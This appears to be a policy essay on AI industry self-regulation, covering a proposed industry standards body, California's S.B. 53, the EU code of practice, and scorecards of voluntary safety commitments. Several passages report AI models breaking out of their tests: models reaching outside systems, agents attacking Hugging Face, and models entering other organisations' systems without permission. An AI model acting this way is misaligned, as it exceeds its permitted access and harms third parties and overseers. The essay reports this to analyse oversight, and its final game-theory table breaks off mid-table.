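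Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed new regulation. The White House had drafted an executive order, but dropped its efforts after their objections and told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first (李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

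The Information reported on 24 September, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that the three companies had decided to go ahead with a standards body without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that they tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The working group has not decided whether the body should also test models itself. By early December the companies had not announced a launch.

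The plan that has advanced furthest no longer includes public supervision, which was the reason for copying FINRA. The authority might still be useful, because common rules for reporting incidents would be better than three companies' separate practices. But a member that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says that outside testing also needs measurement standards and an obligation to fix what the testers find. Only a law could impose that obligation on a company that refused.

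Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have his proposed watchdog working "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Google's and Thomas's versions both remain proposals. Thomas thinks a president could start without Congress by sponsoring a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect its members from antitrust claims, and by having the government buy only from companies that follow the resulting standards. Compulsory membership would still need a statute.

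### Laws that enforce a company's own words

American states and the EU, meanwhile, supervise companies' rules without an industry body. Each company writes its own safety framework, and the law penalises it for failing to follow that framework.

California's S.B. 53 applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights, uses outside evaluators and handles the risks of internal use. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

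The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model, then skips the tests to meet a launch date. S.B. 53 doesn't require anyone to use outside biologists, but the attorney general can sue the developer for breaking its own framework. Without the law, the developer might have faced only some bad publicity.

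New York's RAISE Act will work much like California's law, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeated violations. The new office it creates could eventually require particular tests, whereas California relies on what the developer promised.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives public authorities more influence over what companies promise. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting for the Commission's AI Office, and more than a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups could comment. Model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the signatories that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

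Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. For the riskiest models, signatories must give the office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria, as Stelling and colleagues describe. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

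The two approaches also differ in who sees the framework. California requires developers to publish their frameworks but lets them decide most of the content. Under the EU code, officials see the full framework, while the public may get only a summary. Combining the two approaches would be better than using either alone, and companies that operate in both places already have to prepare for both.

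Congress could replace the state laws. OpenAI has proposed a "reverse federalism", which would turn California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into a national standard and then stop states from making their own, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Several federal proposals were circulating by September:

- The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
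- The FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, identifies as House bill 9925, would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. OpenAI supports it.
- A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

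None of them had become law by early December. An override would make sense if the national rules were at least as strong as the states'. A three-year suspension is riskier, because federal auditors might find a serious problem that no state could then pass a law to address.

### Escalating sanctions and licensed private regulators

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed much of the theory behind this approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and, only if a company keeps disobeying, move on to warnings, then fines, then criminal penalties, and finally the loss of the company's licence. Most companies would cooperate early because they know what could follow, and the regulator could concentrate its staff on those that don't.

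The early enforcement steps need the threat of a shutdown behind them, but a regulator that could only shut developers down would rarely do so. No agency would shut down a large developer over a late report, for example. New York's fines, meanwhile, are too small to make a developer pay for a $20 million safeguard. Suspending a model that earns $1 billion a year for two weeks would cost the developer about $38 million in sales, enough to change its decision without destroying the company. Thomas's plan includes intermediate steps like this, which the American state laws mostly lack.

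Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them and the law punishes violations. S.B. 53 resembles this, except that nobody has to approve the rules. The lack of required approval causes much of the trouble with self-written promises.

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a more competitive arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), when Clark worked at OpenAI. The government would set the required outcome and license private regulators to achieve it, and every developer would have to hire one. If the government required a model to resist at least 99.9% of attempts to extract instructions for a weapon, one regulator might use human testers and another AI agents at a tenth of the cost. The government wouldn't need to know which method was better, as long as it could measure the results.

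Developers would have a reason to hire the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to revoke the licences of regulators that missed dangers. This could work for frequent harms. But a regulator that allowed a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of catastrophe would have about a 99% chance of going a decade without one, in which case its record would look as good as a careful competitor's.

The government would therefore need its own tests to check whether the private regulators were doing their job, and Thomas objects that these would duplicate the regulators' work. He would rather have one industry body do the audits or tell outside auditors which procedures to follow. His objection is fair, but some duplication may be justified when the first visible failure could kill thousands of people.

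### Would companies promise less?

A law that punishes broken promises encourages developers to make weak promises as well as vague ones. Suppose one developer promises safeguards that stop 99% of dangerous requests and achieves 97%, while another promises 80% and achieves 85%. Only the first has broken its framework and could be fined, even though the second developer's model lets through five times as many dangerous requests.

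Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. This happened before California could fine anyone, so fear of the law probably explains little of it. Competition and the difficulty of the science would have been enough to cause the weakening. The law's effect should become clearer as companies revise their frameworks under it.

Making companies explain themselves is a partial remedy. Under California's 30-day rule, a company that weakens a promise must give a public reason, and journalists and competitors can compare the old and new versions of its framework. The company can still go ahead if it's willing to accept the criticism. Requiring companies to state a limit on acceptable risk would help more because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, an explicit limit makes any later weakening visible.

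As a stronger remedy, a supervisor could set minimum standards that require every company to match the best practice any competitor has already adopted. By Stelling and colleagues' scoring, this would triple the median framework's score. The drawback is that a company considering a new safeguard would know that its voluntary promise might become a permanent legal duty for itself and every other company. Some companies would hesitate to make such a promise, though others would welcome a rule that put the same burden on their competitors.

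The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on S.B. 53 alone, but not a reason to reject supervised self-regulation. Under Thomas's plan, the agency could reject a weak rule or write a better one, whereas California's attorney general can only enforce what a company chose to promise.

### Would the body serve its members?

An industry body might be able to write better rules and still prefer not to. In 1994, economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, so an investor who bought and resold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been 12.5 cents. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police these dealers, and the SEC responded by requiring more public representation on that body's board. FINRA created a whistleblower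 office after another failure, Bernie Madoff's fraud.

These reforms came after investors had lost money, and waiting for harm is a poor way to learn about catastrophic risks. An AI body would also have perhaps a dozen members instead of 3,000, each far more powerful than a typical broker. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel", according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Some in the industry worry that the planned authority could exclude developers of open models from writing the standards.

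The main protection Thomas recommends is a board with an independent majority, similar to FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But on a board split this way, industry governors who all voted together would need only two independent votes to win, so much depends on who chooses the independents. Thomas would have a committee with an independent majority nominate them, and each candidate would need majorities among both the industry governors and the sitting independents. This would produce people the industry respects, but it would also let the industry block critics it finds too tough. A few seats that the companies can't veto would be safer.

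Thomas also notes that the members are rivals, so some company will usually gain from strict enforcement against another. That is plausible when one developer cuts corners, but less so when a rule would slow all of them down, so the government agency has to be willing to act in those cases. He sensibly wants the agency, not the industry body, to decide which companies must join, since members would otherwise choose which of their competitors bear the burden of membership.

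He considers the danger to smaller competitors fairly small, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little. This argument works for companies that train the largest models, but it is weaker for a company that adapts an open model cheaply and then has to pay for the same tests.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed another way to guard against regulatory capture, which was to give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the power to bring cases themselves. None of the 2026 plans goes that far. Hassabis would give seats to independent experts and open-source developers, but a patients' group or a union may care about risks that neither would raise.

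### Would supervision bring back the delays?

The Cato Institute makes almost the opposite objection, that the government would end up running the body. When Congress set up the system in the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" but hoped never to use it. Private regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve and change the industry's rules.

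Courts also favor public supervision, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private body that could keep a model off the market would need similar supervision, and each added review would bring back some of the delay that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

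Cato would have several private bodies write standards and run tests, each under an agency that knows the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. Decisions to block a model would stay with the government or need its prompt review. Cato is right to keep the most coercive decisions in public hands, but its division by subject is less convincing. A model that could both hack a laboratory and help design a virus would fall under two bodies, and no existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the risk of losing control of an AI.

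Delays may also be shorter than in finance. The SEC has to review rule changes from many organisations that together govern thousands of firms, whereas an AI agency would supervise one body and perhaps a dozen developers. Congress could set review deadlines measured in months and let small updates to tests take effect immediately, as FINRA's minor rule changes do.

Thomas argues that a private board has become more valuable since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but couldn't dismiss the board. This protection is limited, since the president would still control the agency that approves the board's rules and can veto its members. Thomas therefore wants the statute to restrict which rules the agency may change, require the agency to give reasons, and let the board challenge it in court.

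## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

How much supervision AI companies need depends partly on whether they keep their promises without it. Since 2023 they have made several joint promises to governments and the public, and researchers have checked the older ones. Companies have mostly kept the promises that required little of them. For many of the others, there is no public evidence either way.

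### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first large set of promises in July 2023, at the request of the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains eight commitments:

- test models for dangers, using both staff and outside experts, in exercises known as red-teaming
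- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance through watermarks
- publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
- prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
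- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The promises on testing and reporting are fairly specific. Companies promise to publish the safety evaluations and adversarial testing results for each significant new model, except for details too dangerous to disclose. Other promises, such as the one to support AI that helps meet society's greatest challenges, are so vague that a company could hardly break them.

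None of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in safety tests. A company could discover that its model helped novices make a nerve agent, publish a vague report and release the model without breaking any of them. That would contradict the preamble, which says companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe, but the preamble isn't one of the commitments.

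The scope clause weakens the promises further. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the clause lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers nearly every important model since. If it means the time of each model's release, the clause covers only models that are more powerful than every competitor when they appear, and a company whose new model came second would not have to publish a report on it.

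This ambiguity mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and explained that it was not a frontier model. Nobody had the job of deciding whether that was a fair answer. The answer was fair if the frontier moves as models improve, but if the frontier stayed where it was in 2023, OpenAI had probably broken its promise, because GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4.

For the companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model. This was sensible, since a smaller developer might never have built the most powerful model in the industry. But the clause still doesn't cover a cheaper model slightly weaker than the company's best, even if far more people use it.

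The companies also intended to keep the commitments only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but the commitments don't specify whose regulations count. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's S.B. 53 now cover some of these issues, so a company could argue that part of its promise has lapsed. A critic could reply that only a federal law would count, and Congress hasn't passed one.

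The Biden White House described the promises as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The next administration abandoned that plan and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments, so they seem to remain in effect. The officials who had offered to remind companies of them left office in January 2025.

### Scoring 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of these promises. The averages differ slightly between versions of the paper, and the figures here come from the abridged version for the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society.

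The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own words. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what each indicator describes, counting only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company got one point for each indicator with sufficient evidence and none for the others.

Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The commitments' vague wording caused many of the disagreements, so the scores partly reflect how the researchers interpreted what each company had promised.

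One indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. The White House never defined "empower", so the researchers required a company to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because they had made trust and safety assessments part of their launch preparations and had authorised their teams to block malicious users.

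The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, got no point. A company with a large, powerful team that it never described would score the same as a company with no team. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so it scored 83.3%. If it already had such a team, describing it on its website could have raised the score to 86.7%.

OpenAI scored highest, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each got 66.7%. The average was 53.3% and the median 50%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

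The averages hide large differences between promises. The table gives the number of companies, out of 16, for which Wang and colleagues found enough evidence.

| Promise | Companies with enough public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
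| Test for every risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The promises that nearly every company kept took little effort, and some were good for business. For example, publishing a report on what a model can do also advertises the model. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Far fewer kept the promises that took more effort or gave outsiders some power. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly.

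Even the 53.3% average somewhat overstates how well companies did. They scored 92.2% on average for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got full scores because they made no models that produce either. Without the four indicators for that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%. Palantir, which made no such models, would fall from 37% to 27%.

### When silence suggests a broken promise

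Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. If Amazon and Google met one each, the total is 8 out of a possible 48 points, or 17%.

That figure doesn't mean 83% of the protections were missing. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against spies, and it never promised to publish them. Some signatories also hardly develop their own models. Still, for each of the three indicators, at least one company had enough public evidence, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

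Companies scored only 34.4% for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and half of them scored zero. This is much stronger evidence of broken promises. A reward works only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has a strong reason to announce it.

A company's silence is stronger evidence that it broke a promise when companies that comply are likely to publicise it. Suppose 60% of companies keep a promise, and those that break it never claim to have kept it. If 95% of the companies that keep it publish evidence, there is about a 7% chance that a silent company kept it. If 30% publish evidence, as might happen with security, the chance is about 51%. A single score for all 30 indicators combines these two kinds of silence.

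In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories about their commitments for *MIT Technology Review*, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies were broadly consistent with the scores. The companies had worked on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but Heikkilä found less evidence of progress on sharing information, publishing reports and rewarding outsiders. This makes it less likely that the scores are low only because companies understate their work.

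### Did signing change what companies did?

A company can keep a promise without changing what it does. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 and published a system card for it in March 2023, four months before it promised to do this kind of testing and reporting.

The scores suggest companies often promised what they were already doing. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspect the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other companies 40.7%. The forum's members were mostly the richest developers, with large safety teams and much to lose from bad publicity, so they might have scored well without signing anything.

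The forum itself may be an exception. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they promised to establish or join such a body. The promise probably affected at least the timing.

A good estimate of the promises' effect would need scores from before the companies signed, and scores from similar companies that never signed. Suppose signatories' scores rose from 40% to 70%, while those of similar companies that had not signed rose from 30% to 50%. About 20 points of the signatories' gain would then reflect improvement across the industry, and signing might explain the other 10. The study has only one set of scores and covers no companies that stayed out, so it can't separate the effect of signing from industry-wide improvement. Even a study with that data would have to account for companies choosing whether to sign.

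The scores also don't measure whether anyone became safer. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited useful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. This rule is consistent, but two companies with the same score may be protecting the public to very different degrees.

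This year's accidents show that a good score doesn't guarantee that a company is safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all among the six best scorers, and models from all three have since reached outside systems during tests. These accidents didn't necessarily break any 2023 promise, since the commitment on testing concerned major public releases and didn't require companies to contain models during tests.

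### Other scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has outside experts grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, the highest grade given. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human abilities. Companies can report unpublished work by answering a questionnaire. The grades cover a company's safety as a whole, so a company could get a poor grade for not doing something it never promised to do.

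The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by a Stanford-led group that includes some of the researchers behind the White House study, measures something closer to what companies promised on public reporting. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The group had changed the indicators and the list of companies, so the fall exaggerates how much companies' behaviour worsened. Even so, the scores give little support to the hope that companies would become more open after promising to.

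### Two more specific promises

Even specific promises can be hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on superalignment, its project to control AI much smarter than people, over four years. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the superalignment team, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the project, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

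Outsiders could not have discovered this themselves, because OpenAI published neither the total nor the team's share. If the total had been 100,000 chips, the team would have been due the equivalent of 20,000, but only insiders could have known whether it had 20,000 or 2,000. A specific promise therefore helps the public only if someone discloses the figures needed to check it.

The pact on the 2024 elections that 27 technology companies eventually joined had almost the opposite weakness, because it produced plenty of public activity but no measure of success. The pact was launched at the Munich Security Conference that February and committed the companies to work against AI content meant to deceive voters, for example by detecting it, labelling it and informing the public.

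The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, later checked what the signatories had done. Companies had announced various measures, but the pact had set no benchmarks and required no progress reports, so the public couldn't tell how well most of them had kept their promises. AI fakes did less damage in 2024 than many people had feared, but that doesn't show that the companies' measures worked. Perhaps few people tried to deceive voters this way, or voters were hard to fool.

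### The promise made in Seoul

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments were easier to check because they had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. If a company couldn't keep a risk below its threshold, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

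This went well beyond the White House commitments, which never required a company to stop. But the companies set their own thresholds. They could also withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the public benefit justified.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, and ten of them were among the original 16. That is a better record than the average in the White House study. Several of the ten had published their frameworks only days before the summit, so the deadline probably influenced them. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the six of the original 16 missing from METR's list.

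Publishing a document by the deadline was also the easiest part of the commitment. xAI published only a draft, which applied to future models, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline too, publishing the final framework in August 2025. Many of the other frameworks lacked the measurable risk limits that would have made the promise to stop meaningful.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent, *Time* reported. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians had a good point, since people were already using the model while its safety results were unavailable. But Google could also defend its position, because the commitments don't specify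 how soon after a release a company must publish.

The promise to stop is more important, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since weakened it with the clauses about competitors in their own policies. Neither clause automatically breaks the Seoul promise, because a company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it. A company can therefore technically keep the promise while accepting a risk it once called intolerable.

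### The 2026 Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord isn't limited to future systems that outperform people at everything (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The Accord is only two pages long, including the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should have for frontier models:

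1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They should also prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
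4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It covers training as well as release, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. It also requires companies to fix what their testers find, which the 2023 text did not explicitly do. The wording on hacking addresses a kind of accident that has already happened. Anthropic alone has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

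The Accord is weaker on openness. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model within their scope, whereas under the Accord the auditors report to the board. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the American people and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). The audits won't do much for the public's confidence unless companies choose to publish the findings.

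The Accord sets no penalties or deadlines. It also doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, which Desai (2026) criticises in *Schellman CEO*, although Desai's firm sells such assessments. The Biden White House presented its commitments as a step towards binding law, whereas the Accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

All the Accord's signatories except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The other five averaged about 71% in the White House study, ranging from 50% for Nvidia to 83.3% for OpenAI. That record suggests they will set up most of the committees and controls the Accord describes but publish much less about how well these work. It is only a rough guide, because the Accord's commitments are different and the study covered behaviour up to 2024.

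Much of what the signatories could already cite as compliance with the Accord began before it or for other reasons. OpenAI's board committee, Anthropic's Risk Reports and the plan for a joint standards body all predate it, and Zuckerberg gave a different reason for strengthening Meta's independent directors. These measures may be useful, but crediting them to the Accord in a future scorecard would be a mistake.

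The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The link to the Accord is clearer here because Altman tied the perplexity proposal to it. OpenAI and Anthropic are at least debating a standard in public, although they have not agreed on one. Two months is too short to judge the other commitments, especially since they have no deadlines.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations that would have improved the Accord. A commitment should specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. It should fit the company's role, which would help with Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. It should let the public verify compliance, for example by requiring each signatory to publish a report after six months. For the Accord, that report would be due on 29 March 2027.

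Such a report would need some detail to be useful. One company might hire an auditor for a week and show it only written policies, while another might give an auditor three months and access to its internal systems. Both would pass a yes-or-no test of whether they kept their promise to have an external audit. Readers could tell the two apart if the report gave the auditor's name, the length of the audit, the access the auditor had and the problems it found.

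The Accord's promise to stop models from entering other people's systems may be its easiest to check from outside, because the owner of a hacked system may notice and complain, whatever the company's auditors told its board. But complaints reveal failures only after they happen. They wouldn't help identify a model that could assist in making a biological weapon but that nobody had yet misused.

### The Dumfries House Principles

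The newest set of promises is the loosest. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider shared principles for the technology. After further confidential discussions, the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran them, published the results on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Participants came from companies including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

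The ten principles described in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) call for AI to serve people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier", and for a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. They also call for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, according to *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

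The Ditchley Foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not being one. According to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026), they have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. A researcher who wanted to score companies against them, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments, would first have to decide which companies had promised anything.

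The researcher would then have to decide what "prudence" requires. A company could claim to be prudent because it paused releases of new advanced models, as Anthropic did, or because it tested models for safety while continuing to release them. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed the principles and said companies had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". OpenAI could let others check whether it meets that responsibility by publishing which test results would lead it to delay a release, and for how long.

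## Why companies are reluctant to share decisions

A company can share a decision by explaining it to outsiders, or by giving them a say before it takes effect. Suppose testers find that a new model gives novices some help with growing a virus. The company could explain its decision by publishing the test results, the limit it applied and its reasons for going ahead. It could give others a say by showing the results to outside biologists before the release and agreeing to wait if they objected.

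A company can disclose a lot while giving outsiders very little say in its decisions, or the reverse. Anthropic publishes long Risk Reports, and its outside reviewers may publish their criticism, but they can't stop a release. If a company let a government agency veto its models in secret, the agency would have a say, but the public would still learn nothing.

### Reasons for keeping a decision secret

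Security is the best reason for companies to withhold information. Publishing the prompts that got past a company's filters would help attackers as much as researchers. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove information from the public version of a Risk Report if somebody could use it to cause harm. The company may also remove material to comply with the law, to protect people's privacy or its intellectual property, or for other reasons it doesn't list. Keeping dangerous details and personal information private clearly serves the public. But security is rarely a good reason to hide who made a decision, what limit they applied or whether anyone objected.

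Trade secrets mainly serve the company, though the public has some interest in them too, because a company that can't profit from an expensive discovery has less reason to pay for the research. But the details outsiders need to judge a risk are often the ones a competitor would copy. Thomas notes that information about training data and safety tests is either proprietary or exists only as insiders' know-how.

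Confidential reviewers solve much of this problem. Anthropic promises its reviewers a nearly complete version of the Risk Report. The reviewers must keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential, but they can publish their disagreements and judge whether the company removed too much from the public version. California's S.B. 53 also protects secrets. When the state's Office of Emergency Services reports to the legislature, it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the statute's text on CounselStack.

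The more a company publishes about its procedures, the easier it is to accuse of breaking them, especially now that S.B. 53 can penalise such breaches. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. It promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give the model a tier from one to three for each kind.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law at least three times. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had published no tiers for its major releases since May. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework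 doesn't cover loss of control.

If a court counted three violations, it could fine OpenAI at most $3 million. If it counted every missing tier for three models as a separate violation, there would be 12, and the maximum fine would be $12 million. OpenAI could easily afford either, but its lawyers might still conclude that a shorter framework would have been safer.

Fear of such lawsuits serves the company much more than the public. Its one public benefit is that it discourages claims a company can't support. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep the document that satisfies S.B. 53 separate from their main safety policy. This may let them write more freely in the main policy, but readers must work out which promises a court would enforce.

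### Reasons for not giving outsiders a say

Explaining a decision afterwards takes some staff time, but consulting people beforehand can delay the release and the resulting sales. The answer may also arrive too late to be useful. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more about the biological risks of its models, but reports that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

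Delaying a release can hurt the public as well as the company when it holds back something valuable, such as a model that gives better medical advice, but a few more weeks can also reveal a serious danger. Nobody knows in advance whether a delay will help the public, and the company is the one that loses sales by waiting.

Competition law gives companies a reason not to decide jointly with rivals. If OpenAI and Google agreed to release nothing for two months, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to restrict supply. The law protects the public here, because companies could use a safety pact to keep prices high or shut out a newcomer. But Thomas expects companies to keep sacrificing safety at the margin until they have a lawful way to coordinate. Competition law doesn't stop a company from asking independent biologists or a patients' group about a planned release, though, so it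 can't be the reason companies seldom give such people a vote.

Investors may object to any arrangement that lets outsiders block a company's income. Thomas describes how a company that spends more on safety loses customers because it releases its models later. It may then lose the investors who would have paid for the computing power its next model needs. Avoiding these losses serves the public only if the company is more careful than whoever would replace it.

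Selling shares can also make a company more open, because it must first warn investors about risks. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for automating AI research.

### The race as a two-company game

Imagine that two companies each have a new model ready and must decide whether to consult outsiders before releasing it. The table gives one company's gains, in arbitrary units.

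| The company's choice | The rival consults | The rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | 3 | 1 |
| Skip | 4 | 2 |
| Skip and pay a penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

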